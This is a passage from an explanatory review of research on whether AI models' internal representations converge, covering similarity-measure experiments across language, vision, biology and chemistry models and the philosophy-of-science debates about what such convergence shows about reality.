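Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same kind of data as their collection grew to a million, to test whether any two models would disagree with so many candidates. With k = 1, the score for two OpenLLaMA language models stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and the score for two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The score for two image models from different families was lower but also fairly stable. None of these scores fell by more than half, whereas the score between pictures and text fell about fiftyfold.

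The remaining similarity is far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours among 15 million. Koepke and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant. Two models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail, and a score of 0.008 is far from full agreement.

When Koepke and colleagues instead increased k with the size of the collection, the score stayed about the same. They counted the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbours, so k was 10 among about a thousand items and 10,000 among a million. The link with capability also depended on k. Among a million candidates, better language models matched DINOv2 noticeably more closely on their nearest 10,000 neighbours, but not on their nearest ten.

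Gröger and colleagues called the neighbour score "local", but ten items out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 percent, and the other values of k they tried were larger. In a collection that small, the score can show whether two models both group churches with churches, but not whether they agree on which churches are most alike. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the similarity that survived Gröger and colleagues' shuffling correction is itself coarse. They seem right, because the correction removes only similarity due to chance, which was never the main problem with the neighbour score. The score still fell after repeating the search for the best layers at each size and applying the shuffling correction.

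#### Are the captions to blame?

Agreement between two image models is hard to compare with agreement between an image model and a language model, because both image models receive the same picture while the language model receives only a caption. If the caption omits the angle of a car, no language model could use the angle to find neighbours, however well it represented cars.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by having Google's Gemini write descriptions of about 500 words for a million pictures. With these descriptions, the scores were higher at every collection size but still fell as the collection grew. On ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into a thousand categories, longer descriptions increased the similarity between text and images only up to about 100 to 250 words. The similarity then levelled off well below that between two image models.

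This makes it unlikely that captions with too little detail explain the whole gap. Missing information could still play a part, since 500 words cannot record everything in a photograph, and the details in a model-written description depend on the model that wrote it. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by turning an image into text and back into an image, then checking what is lost.

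Another of their experiments exposes a fault in the neighbour score. Real pictures have many possible captions, and a caption can fit many pictures, but the Wikipedia test pairs each picture with a single caption. When they added up to a dozen images per caption, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA on the same data barely changed. The models' representations had not changed, but the image model's list of nearest neighbours now filled up with other images of the same caption, while the language model's list could include only different captions. Koepke and colleagues treat this drop as a limitation of the measure and do not count it against convergence.

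#### What pictures and text do share

Koepke and colleagues used the ImageNet categories to separate coarse structure from fine. For this, they also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by similarity in each model and then correlates the two rankings. Unlike CKA, RSA gives the order of two pairs as much weight when their similarities are nearly tied as when they differ greatly.

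The similarity between text and image models reached 83 to 92 percent of the level between image models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent when measured by RSA. The results differ because CKA depends mostly on a few of the directions along which items vary in the representations. Three directions supplied 80 percent of its weight. The RSA score between text and images was 0.75 with only those three, and adding all the others lowered it to 0.55. Each model ordered the items consistently along the added directions, so they were not noise, but text and image models used them differently.

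Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images share broad categories but not a representation. They describe image and language models as having overlapping *Umwelten*. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for each animal's own perceptual world, such as the warmth a tick senses or the echoes a bat hears.

Their own results suggest a slightly softer conclusion. Among photographs in the same category, such as one breed of dog, the RSA score between text and images was 77 to 85 percent of the score between image models, a higher share than for the full ranking of all pairs. So with long enough descriptions, the models share a good deal of fine structure. The collapse in neighbour scores shows that they rarely pick the same closest match among millions, which is a more demanding test.

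#### Has the trend continued?

If models are converging, newer language models should match image models better than the ones from 2024 did. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test on 55 language models, using the same 1,024 items and k = 10. They fitted a line to the scores of the 19 models from the original study and used it to predict the scores of the 36 newer ones.

The answer depended on how capability was measured. On tests close to ordinary text prediction, the line was still somewhat useful for predicting the newer models' scores. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, it predicted them worse than guessing their average. Similarity to DINOv2 had levelled off while performance on these tests kept rising. The same was true of newer models trained only on text prediction, so later training in following instructions or reasoning was not the cause. CKA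 and RSA, corrected by shuffling, showed no continuing trend on any of the tests.

The language models may not be the only cause of the plateau. Koepke and colleagues compared them with four sizes of DINOv2, an image model that did not improve over the same period. An image model with limited information could hold the score down. The researchers leave for future work a test in which both the language and image models improve. The newest language models they tested are also open ones such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, which by late 2026 are well behind the best. The 2024 trend did not continue in these models, but the results can't show where it would end with stronger language and image models.

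### Language models on the same questions

Models that all process text should match more easily. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Most of its averages cover the 14 smaller models, which have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

They sorted the questions by how many of the 14 models answered correctly. If models become alike by getting the world right, they should be most alike on the questions that they can answer. Usama and Chang found the reverse:

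| | Questions | CKA | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0–4 models correct) | 201 | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy (10–14 models correct) | 224 | 0.830 | 0.584 |

Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. For common sense, the difference was close to zero, so most of the effect comes from science and popular misconceptions.

Similarity also depended on the layer. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier on each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and divided each network at the layer where the classifier first beat chance. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to process a question in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer. Some of this difference may be trivial, since the last layers prepare a word from the model's vocabulary, which varies between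 models.

They then tested whether models share information about whether their answers are correct. A classifier trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66 percent of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time. Deleting the information the classifier relied on changed only 1.5 percent of answers in one test and 5.5 percent in a larger one. These results are weak evidence that models share knowledge about correctness, and weaker evidence that they use it.

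#### Did they correct for width?

Usama and Chang used ordinary CKA without a shuffling correction. They list as a limitation that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of sample size to width, and say that centring the data and checking with neighbour scores reduce the problem. Neighbour scores do help, but centring does not, since Gröger and colleagues also got their inflated scores from centred data.

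Some of the CKA results are therefore more reliable than others. Inflation from width is unlikely to explain the difference between hard and easy questions, because the two groups are similar in size and the same models answered both. It is also unlikely to explain the drop in later layers, which are as wide as the earlier ones. But Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.912 on the five questions that every model answered correctly. That figure is almost meaningless, because with five items and thousands of numbers per vector, even random representations would score close to 1.

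The paper gives the same neighbour scores, to three decimal places, for k = 5 in one place and k = 10 in another. Two separate calculations would be very unlikely to give identical results, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The scores are far above chance in either case.

#### Untrained networks

Untrained networks with random parameters were more similar to one another than the trained models were, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Usama and Chang infer that language models start out similar and learning makes them less so, the opposite of what the Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests.

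The CKA figures alone would not establish that the untrained networks are similar, because width can inflate raw CKA. When Gröger and colleagues fed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, raw CKA rose with width while corrected CKA stayed at zero. But the neighbour score, which width does not inflate, was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 against 0.435, so their similarity must come from something other than learning. The networks have similar designs and all receive the same questions. Two questions that share most of their words may well end up close together even in an untrained network.

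This explanation does not work for pictures and captions, because the two networks then receive different inputs. The results from untrained networks therefore don't justify dismissing the similarity between language and vision. However, part of the similarity between two language models could exist before training, so comparisons within one kind of data call for caution, including those that Koepke and colleagues use as a yardstick. Running the same comparison on untrained networks at each collection size would show how much of the similarity exists before training.

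### Translating between models

Besides comparing similarity scores, researchers have used several methods to convert one model's vectors into another's, which should be possible if the two models organise their inputs in the same way.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates between the representations of different text models without any examples of matching vectors, using only a separate collection of vectors from each model. The method relies on cycle consistency, meaning that a vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started. A translator could meet this condition while swapping all the dog vectors with all the car vectors, provided it swapped them back on the return trip. The translations must therefore also fit the overall shape of the other model's collection. The method can pair up the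 right meanings only if the two collections are arranged in much the same way.

This is good evidence that text models share more than a few broad categories. It is consistent with the work of Koepke and colleagues, who also found that language models have many of the same closest neighbours, even among a million candidates. Their doubts are about comparisons between text and images. The nearest equivalent evidence for those comparisons is Schnaus and colleagues' matching of pictures to words. Koepke and colleagues point out that those experiments used collections of only about a hundred categories, so the models only had to agree about categories, not individual pictures.

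Other researchers use a method called stitching, in which they feed the output of a layer in one network through a simple connecting layer into another network. Huh and colleagues describe several successes. In one, a single linear map from an image model to a language model was enough for the combined model to caption pictures and answer questions about them. In another, researchers used similarities to a set of reference items to connect an encoder for English text to a decoder for French, without training a connecting layer.

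Stitching shows that one network can use information that another has extracted. But the connecting layer can stretch and rearrange the vectors, so the two networks' kernels need not match. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work in which stitched networks performed well although their internal representations differed.

Testing whether a rotation can map one model's representations onto another's is stricter, because a rotation leaves the kernel unchanged. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, including Huh's co-author Phillip Isola, found that a rotation, possibly with a reflection, can do this for independently trained models. But these were models like CLIP, which learn from pictures and captions together. Their training directly rewards them for placing a picture near its caption, so the result gives little evidence about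 whether a model trained only on text and one trained only on images would arrive at the same arrangement.

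## Why models converge

Up to 2024, better image and text models shared more nearest neighbours in small collections, and similarity across whole kernels may have grown too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting the best score from a search over layers can itself remove such a trend, so the question remains open. Whatever similarity is real could have three causes:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
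|---|---|---|
| The world constrains every good model | Good models of the same things become alike, even if their data and designs have little in common | Equally good models of the same things that stay different |
| Models share data made by people | Similarity rises and falls with how much the models' data, or the human sources behind it, overlap | Strong similarity between models whose data have no human source in common |
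| Models share designs and training methods | Similarity follows design, and some of it exists before training | Networks of very different designs that become alike through training |

All three could be true at once, so most of the experiments are really about how much each one contributes.

### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

Huh and colleagues favour the world as the main cause and propose three pressures through which it acts.

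One reason models converge is the number of tasks they have to do. A network that only has to tell day from night can do so by measuring brightness, and countless representations of a picture include its brightness. If the network must also name animals, judge distances and recognise rain, most of those representations no longer work. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so models that do many tasks have less room to differ. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. More data has a similar effect, because each example adds a constraint. Even next-word prediction involves many tasks, since the model has to continue recipes, court rulings and chess commentaries.

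Greater capacity is another pressure toward convergence. Suppose one representation is best for a given training objective. Two small networks may be unable to compute it and can end up with different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to reach it, even if their designs differ.

But a large network can also fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues expect the third pressure, a preference for simple fits, to grow with network size and steer large networks towards the same solution.

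These pressures explain why models trained on the same problem might find the same solution, but they don't show that the problem comes from the world itself. People choose the tasks, and the examples come from whatever people recorded. Huh and colleagues say their prediction that larger models will make fewer false statements holds only if future training data are "a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements".

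"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" limits its argument to systems that perform many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each might do best with a shortcut that ignores most of reality. The paper reports that robotics had not yet shown the same level of convergence, and attributes this partly to slow, expensive hardware that restricts the training data.

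### The colour study

Huh and colleagues best illustrate their idea with the colour study, in which neighbouring pixels in pictures and colour words in language models both produced roughly the same layout of colours as human perception. The language part builds on 2021 work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that the match with human perception improved as the models grew and became better at predicting text.

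Counting pixels could produce this match because colours that look alike tend to occur together. A red ball, for example, has a bright side and a shaded side, so different reds often sit next to each other, while red and turquoise seldom do. Shared network design probably doesn't explain the match, because the image layout came from a table of counts.

It is much harder to tell whether models converge because of the world itself or because of how humans record it. A digital photograph stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. Two mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to a person will usually get nearly the same three numbers, so the camera has applied something like human colour vision before anyone analyses the pixels. A better test would use images that record many separate wavelengths, including the ultraviolet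 light that bees see. If those images gave a different layout of colours, much of the original match would be due to cameras being built for human eyes.

### The world as people record it

Critics of the Platonic reading extend this point from colour to all the data. Cameras record roughly the light people can see, and microphones record roughly the sounds they can hear. People decide where to point the camera and which pictures to keep, and they write about what interests them, in categories that suit their needs. Cars are common in both photographs and text because people drive them. An image model and a text model that both learn about cars may have learned what people's pictures and sentences have in common.

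These critics accept that models converge and would have expected it. They think models are converging on the human-scale world as people record it. They regard the big web datasets as overlapping samples of one source, the human internet, so they find agreement between models trained on those datasets much less impressive.

According to this argument, scientific instruments do not remove the problem, because observation is theory-laden. The philosophers of science Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn argued, in books published in 1958 and 1962, that what people observe depends partly on the theories they already hold. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because theory predicted the Higgs boson, and they analysed the collisions using that theory. Data is shaped both by the theories used to design instruments and by the interests of the people who decide which results to keep.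 A civilisation with other senses and theories might have collected very different data about the same planet.

The critics argue that training a model on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together would give it a wider view than web photographs alone, but still a human one. People made all of these datasets: engineers chose the resolution of the satellite images, and medical scans reflect the diagnostic categories of human medicine. The critics also argue from physics that theories for different scales do not join up smoothly, so pooled data might not lead to a single representation.

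The reply is right about selection, but it proves less than it seems to. Thermometer readings depend on the temperature, even though people design the thermometers and decide where to hang them. Similarly, pooled data can have gaps left by human choices and still contain facts that nobody put there. However, pooling cannot fill a gap that all the datasets share.

The critics also expect that models trained only on subjects such as galaxies or quantum simulations would converge on something quite different from today's models. They may be right, but this would be weak evidence against the world explanation, because there is no reason to expect models of different things to match. A fair test would compare models of the same things, trained on data that different people collected and processed.

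### Experiments that vary the data

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of shared training data directly. They trained pairs of small networks, including image classifiers and language models, and controlled the proportion of training examples that both networks in a pair saw. In nearly all settings, pairs with more examples in common had more similar representations.

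They also varied the tasks while keeping the pictures the same. Each picture combined a shape, a digit and a colour. In one pair of classifiers, one named the shape and the other the digit. In other pairs, each classifier named two features, one of which they shared. In the last pair, both named all three. Similarity tended to rise with the overlap, as the multitask hypothesis predicts. But classifiers that shared more features also had to name more, so the experiment can't separate the effect of doing more tasks from the effect of doing the same ones. Overlap in both data and tasks had the strongest effect.

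Shared data is therefore a cause of similarity, at least in small models. The experiments do not show how much similarity would remain without it, because even if two networks had no training examples in common, their examples would still come from the same dataset.

Some results from biology are hard to explain by shared human data alone. Dury (2026), in *Beyond Expression Similarity*, used records of how cells change when researchers suppress each of 2,285 genes individually. Suppressing genes whose proteins interact often has very different effects, so comparing the effects does not reveal that the genes are related. Dury trained a network on known interacting pairs. On the pairs with dissimilar effects, it scored 0.908 at telling interacting genes from others, where 0.5 is chance and a direct comparison of the effects scored 0.518. In a test on genes absent from training, it scored 0.826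 over all pairs, 0.127 better than direct comparison.

The same method did not transfer to new pairs when Dury applied it to passages of text. Dury suggests that physical relationships generalise better than relationships that happen to hold in one collection of documents. The list of interacting genes came from a database that draws partly on the text of scientific papers, so human descriptions could still have influenced the results. But training only on pairs with experimental evidence worked almost as well, scoring 0.902 on the difficult pairs.

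This is good evidence that physical regularities can determine what a network learns. It is not evidence of convergence, because Dury reused the method but trained a new network on the gene data, so nothing a model had learned from text carried over to biology. The method also failed in one test on cancer drugs, where a network trained on randomly shuffled pairs scored 0.909 and the one trained on real pairs scored 0.850, apparently because both had mostly learned how often each drug appeared.

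Dury's other experiments show that networks can learn order as well as resemblance. In *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026), scrambling the sequence of events in a simulated environment cut a measure of correctly recalled associations from 0.421 to 0.044. But this isn't evidence that the structure comes from the world rather than from people, since the order of events in a novel comes from its author.

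Models with the same design and the same kind of training signal don't always converge. *From Topic to Transition Structure* (2026) compares such networks when they differ in how far they can memorise their data. One reached about 97 percent accuracy on its training pairs but learned links that were useless elsewhere. Another reached only 42.75 percent but learned patterns that also applied to novels outside its training data. This complicates the capacity hypothesis, because a network that can memorise its data is under less pressure to learn the general structure that other networks might share.

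### Shared designs and methods

Huh and colleagues themselves suggest that AI researchers could produce convergence. Researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform as humans do, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues also cite the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's name for how an idea can win because it suits the available hardware. If everyone builds similar networks for similar chips, the resemblance between those networks is weaker evidence about the world.

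Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer updates the representation of a word by mixing in information from other words. The network calculates a weight for each word, called attention. Usama and Chang found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones. They think attention also explains why trained models were most alike on questions the models tended to get wrong. Attention was spread more evenly on those questions. A network that spreads its attention evenly nearly takes a plain average of the words, which any transformer would do in much the same way.

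The evidence for this is only a moderate correlation (0.41 to 0.48 in magnitude) across six models. But Usama and Chang also found that pairs of models were more similar when both answered wrongly (a CKA of 0.959) than when both answered correctly (0.897). That is hard to explain if the world is the only cause of their similarity.

A model's design can also matter more than the source of its data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text only from left to right with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. Measured by CKA, the three were more similar to one another than to FLAN-T5, and design predicted similarity better than training organisation or data source. However, the neighbour score did not separate the two groups, and the comparison covered only four models. Design also tends to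 go together with particular data and training tasks, so the question remains open.

### Models that learn what actions do

Photographs and text are records that a model cannot influence. Some researchers instead train models to predict how a scene will change after a particular action, which might tie the models' representations more closely to how the environment works.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such predictors in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope. The predictors shared a basic design but received the scene through different image networks, which stayed fixed during training. Three kinds of image network, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, were transformers. The fourth, ResNet, was an older design that slides small filters across the picture.

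During training, the predictors that used SigLIP and MAE came to share more nearest neighbours with a strong predictor that used DINOv2. Early in training, predictors were usually less alike than the image networks that fed them, and their similarity then often recovered as they learned, so they had not simply inherited it. Learning the same dynamics seems to have made them more alike, although longer training did not keep raising the similarity scores.

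The predictor that used ResNet did not converge with the others. In the maze, it reached the goal 76 percent of the time, about as often as the predictors that used the three larger versions of DINOv2 (72 to 74 percent). Two models can therefore be equally good at a task without having similar representations. But in the other environments, the ResNet version did much worse than the others. ResNet also passed on the scene in a different format, so its predictor may have had less information to work with.

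The researchers then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with a small trained network in between. A combination of the DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors succeeded 90 percent of the time in the maze. In a harder task involving a wall, it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 90 and 86 percent for the two original predictors. When the first layers came from the MAE predictor, which was weaker at that task, the success rate fell to 2 percent or less. Some of what the predictors learned was interchangeable, but far from all of it. Because they all learned from the same simulations, the experiment can't separate the effect of a shared world from that of shared data.

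### Comparisons with brains

Brains and artificial networks are built so differently that shared design can hardly explain a close match between them. Shared tasks might explain it, since engineers train networks to recognise objects and scenes, and evolution shaped human vision to do the same.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three image networks of the same design from scratch, each on ten million images. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images, and one from microscope images of cells. The researchers then showed all three networks everyday photographs and tested how well a linear map from each network's activity could predict the recorded brain activity of people who had seen the same pictures.

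All three networks became more brain-like with training, including the one trained only on images of cells. Images of very different subjects seem to share enough low-level structure, such as edges, to teach a network some of what the human visual system uses. The network trained on everyday photographs matched best, even in the brain's first visual area. Both the world and the human choice of pictures therefore appear to affect the match. However, the test favoured everyday photographs because the participants were shown everyday photographs.

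Size had a much smaller effect than training. Among versions trained on 1.7 billion photographs, the average correlation with brain activity rose from 0.096 in the smallest to 0.107 in one about fifty times larger. Training raised the average from 0.03 to 0.09 in the researchers' largest network.

For language, López-Cardona and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and judged that they support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis overall. Several of the studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Another found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Scale therefore explains less of the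 match than the overall trend suggests. The match also cannot show that language models have learned about the world independently of people, because people wrote the text the models learned from.

### Molecules and materials

Chemistry is a better test, because the way atoms bind does not depend on how people describe it. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the study The Decoder reported on, compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a line of text that lists its atoms and bonds, while others receive the positions of the atoms in space.

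On small molecules, the text-based and position-based models could be more similar than any pair of language and image models in Huh and colleagues' study. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were nearly twice as similar as that. The world explanation predicts these results, and they also fit the theory well. Huh and colleagues' derivation assumes one-to-one observations, and the two inputs for these small molecules come close to that because the written notation contains most of the information in the atomic positions.

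Training data still had a strong influence. On materials like those in the training data, models with different designs but the same training dataset were more similar than models with the same design but different datasets. On large molecules unlike anything in most of the training sets, models grouped by design instead. Nearly all of them made poor predictions for these molecules, yet their representations contained almost the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a representation that lacks key chemical features.

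So similarity on unfamiliar inputs was a sign of shared failure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* notes that a representation depends on the input as well as the model, so similarity measured on one set of inputs may not hold on another. Testing only familiar materials would not have revealed the collapse.

MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation differed from those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and they point out that one of the other models did much better on a more varied test. That would be consistent with the multitask hypothesis.

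Models that learn from the same approximation could also become alike partly by learning its errors. Most of the position-based models learned to predict energies computed with density functional theory, an approximate method for working out how electrons behave, rather than energies measured in a laboratory. Most of their training datasets used closely related versions of one approximation, known as PBE. MACE-OFF learned from energies computed with a different kind of approximation, but it also trained on different molecules, so nobody can tell from this comparison which difference mattered. Training otherwise identical models on energies from several approximations, and on laboratory measurements where enough exist, would show how much of the similarity comes from the molecules themselves.

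## What shared structure can say about reality

Even if better experiments showed that models do converge and that the world itself is the main cause, it would still be unclear whether the models had learned what the world is like. Scientific theories also come to agree and to predict well, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether this shows that the theories are true.

### From success to truth

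Huh and colleagues compare their idea to convergent realism, a view that Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd defended. According to *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981), convergent realists claim that theories in mature sciences are approximately true, and that the things these theories describe, such as electrons, exist. They also claim that newer theories are closer to the truth than older ones and preserve them as special cases. Finally, they claim that all of this best explains why science works. Putnam made this last point when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and philosophers now call it the no-miracles argument.

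The same reasoning may apply to AI models. If a chemistry model predicts the energies of molecules it has never seen, and another model with a different design and data represents those molecules in the same way, it would be an odd coincidence if neither had learned anything about molecules.

Laudan argues that a theory can be about real things and still fail, and that a theory can succeed even though the thing at its centre does not exist. In the eighteenth century, atomic theory worked so badly that most chemists abandoned it, and the idea that continents move did poorly for about thirty years before geologists accepted a modified version. His list of successful theories about things that do not exist includes those based on phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released; caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat; and the ether, a medium that supposedly filled space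 and carried light.

Realists usually reply that only mature theories that predicted something new should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) points out that the ether and caloric theories pass this test too.

Some philosophers think both sides neglect base rates. Suppose 1 in 100 of the theories that scientists might propose is approximately true, every true theory predicts well, and 5 percent of the false ones also predict well. Then only about 17 percent of the successful theories are true. With other starting figures the answer could be 90 percent, and nobody knows the right figures. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender conclude that people should stop arguing about science as a whole and consider one theory at a time. That is good advice for AI models too. Chemists can investigate whether a particular model has learned a particular property of molecules,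 but there is no known base rate for successful models in general.

### What survives when a theory is replaced

In 1989, the philosopher John Worrall proposed that realists should believe only in the structure that successful theories describe, meaning the mathematical relations involved, a view called structural realism. His example was Augustin-Jean Fresnel, who worked out in the early nineteenth century how much light a surface reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in a solid, elastic ether. James Clerk Maxwell later described light as a disturbance in an electromagnetic field, which is nothing like an elastic solid, but Fresnel's equations still hold. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure. Structural realism thus explains why Fresnel's theory predicted so well without requiring the ether to exist.

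Even phlogiston theory got some structure right. Its supporters thought that burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (turning them to powder by heating) were the same kind of process, and that smelting an ore was the reverse. Chemists still group these processes this way, but now explain them in terms of oxygen.

Structural realism fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis better than Plato's philosophy does. A kernel contains only relations between items, so two models could agree on it without representing what any item is in itself. Henri Poincaré, whom Worrall credits with structural realism, described objective reality as "what is common to many thinking beings and could be common to all". If models count as thinking beings, this comes close to making whatever they converge on objective by definition, even though they could share mistakes, as the prisoners in Plato's cave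 do.

### Newman's objection

In 1927, Bertrand Russell defended a more extreme version, claiming that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world we don't perceive. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that we could then know almost nothing about them.

Newman (1928) begins *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* by explaining that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired up so that a relation holds between two members of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. For example, in a group of four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A has never met C and B has never met D. Four dots joined by lines in a ring have the same structure as this group, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

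Some relation also gives a spoon, a volcano, a sonnet and the moon a ring structure, because in logic a relation is just a set of pairs. The set could be (spoon, volcano), (volcano, sonnet), (sonnet, moon) and (moon, spoon). Any four things can be paired this way. The claim "there is some relation that gives the world structure W" is therefore true of every world with the right number of objects, and we can learn only that number from it.

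One reply is to exclude arbitrary lists of pairs and allow only natural relations, such as causing something or being next to it. This avoids the objection only by adding knowledge that is not purely structural. William Demopoulos objects that scientific theories can also make significant claims about relations that are not natural in this sense. James Ladyman and others go further and reject the definition of a relation as a set of pairs.

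Another reply keeps a theory's words for observable things. Frank Ramsey had shown how to replace only the theoretical terms with "something", so that "electrons leave tracks in cloud chambers" becomes "something leaves tracks in cloud chambers". *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) calls it a confusion to treat the new sentence as only a claim about how many things exist. The sentence is still about tracks. But Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued that a theory's Ramsey version adds very little to its observable predictions. If the theory is consistent, all its observable predictions are true, and the world contains enough objects, then the Ramsey version is automatically true.

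Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman's charge that claims about structure are trivial does not show they are uninformative, and that such claims may be the most anyone can hope for.

#### Is a kernel trivial?

How much a kernel shows about reality depends largely on whether its rows have labels. Without labels, the made-up kernel for dog, wolf and car would fit any three things, because someone could assign the same vectors to a spoon, a volcano and a sonnet.

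Real kernels have labels, since researchers know which picture belongs to which row. They also come from a definite relation that training produced, which in Huh and colleagues' idealised derivation is how often two records occur near each other. Newman accepts that claims about the structure of a definite relation are important, so his objection does not make the similarity between two models' kernels trivial.

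Experiments that match pictures to words without captions confirm this. Ramidi and Scharp report that a classifier built this way by Schnaus and colleagues was right 51.1 percent of the time on a test with ten categories, where chance is 10 percent. It could not have beaten chance if every structure were equally easy to find everywhere. Ramidi and Scharp also cite work in which the evidence for the correct matching was stronger with more concepts. This makes sense because an item's similarities to a thousand others identify it better than its similarities to five.

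Still, the labels and similarities are those of records, so the claim that survives Newman's objection is about the data, such as that pictures of dogs are more like pictures of wolves than like pictures of cars. It supports a claim about the events behind the data only with a further assumption that connects the two, such as one-to-one observation.

### What the models converge on

*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence and the use of kernels to measure it, but similarly argues that the mathematics of the hypothesis does not require Plato's ideal forms. Kernels compare representations only by their internal relations, and the derivation ends in a co-occurrence statistic of the data-generating process.

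The paper offers an alternative based on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things we call games need not all have one feature in common. Instead, they resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. On this account, pictures and words match because people use both in the same activities, under the same physical limits. Those activities change, so the structure that models share reflects a particular time.

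The word "mouse" fits this account well. It began to appear near "keyboard" when people started using computers, and this would have changed a kernel learned from text even though the animals themselves had not changed. Molecules fit the account less well, because chemists could change everything about how they write down molecules without affecting which ones react. The paper seems right about what the mathematics establishes, but its explanation of convergence works better for some parts of a kernel than for others.

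Ramidi and Scharp argue that what representations are supposed to converge to is poorly defined. Huh and colleagues write that knowing P(Z), the probability distribution of events, would amount to having a world model. Ramidi and Scharp reply that representations cannot converge to P(Z), because it produces the events and does not represent anything. Knowledge of P(Z) might be a representation, but then either networks literally know things or "knowledge" is a metaphor.

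This is partly a dispute about wording. People can say that two maps are converging on a town's layout without thinking the town is a map. The mathematical derivation also gives a more precise endpoint, the table of PMIs.

A more serious difficulty is that there are many such tables, because someone has to decide what counts as one event and how close together two events must be to count as co-occurring. Where weather lasts for days, rain is strongly associated with rain if the limit is an hour. If the limit is a year, most pairs come from unrelated spells of weather, and the PMIs are close to zero. Both tables are accurate, and nothing about the weather makes an hour the correct limit, so each choice could lead to a different endpoint.

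Shared structure also extends to things that do not exist. Ramidi and Scharp point out that a model of English and a model of Portuguese will both place the word for "dragon" near the words for "serpent" and "monster", and they expect image models to do the same with pictures. This happens because people tell and draw similar stories, so the truth the models have learned is about people.

### What a representation is about

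Matching kernels also don't determine what each representation refers to. Landau and Keren explain this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a network enters some state whenever it sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. If the state represents dogs, the network is wrong about the horse, but if it represents "dogs, or horses in bad light", the network has made no mistake. Correlation favours the second interpretation, since the state correlates perfectly with the longer description and only imperfectly with dogs. The state also correlates with everything on the path from the dog to the network, including the pattern of light that enters the camera.

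If two models both treat badly lit horses as dogs, their kernels will match on those pictures. Comparing the kernels will not show whether the models share a mistake or an unusual category.

According to teleosemantics, one influential answer, a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating. In animals, these functions come from evolution. AI models did not evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that learning can also create such functions, once a system has had feedback and settled into successful habits. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how the later parts of a network use a state. If they use it to predict barking, "dog" becomes a better interpretation than "dog, or horse in bad light".

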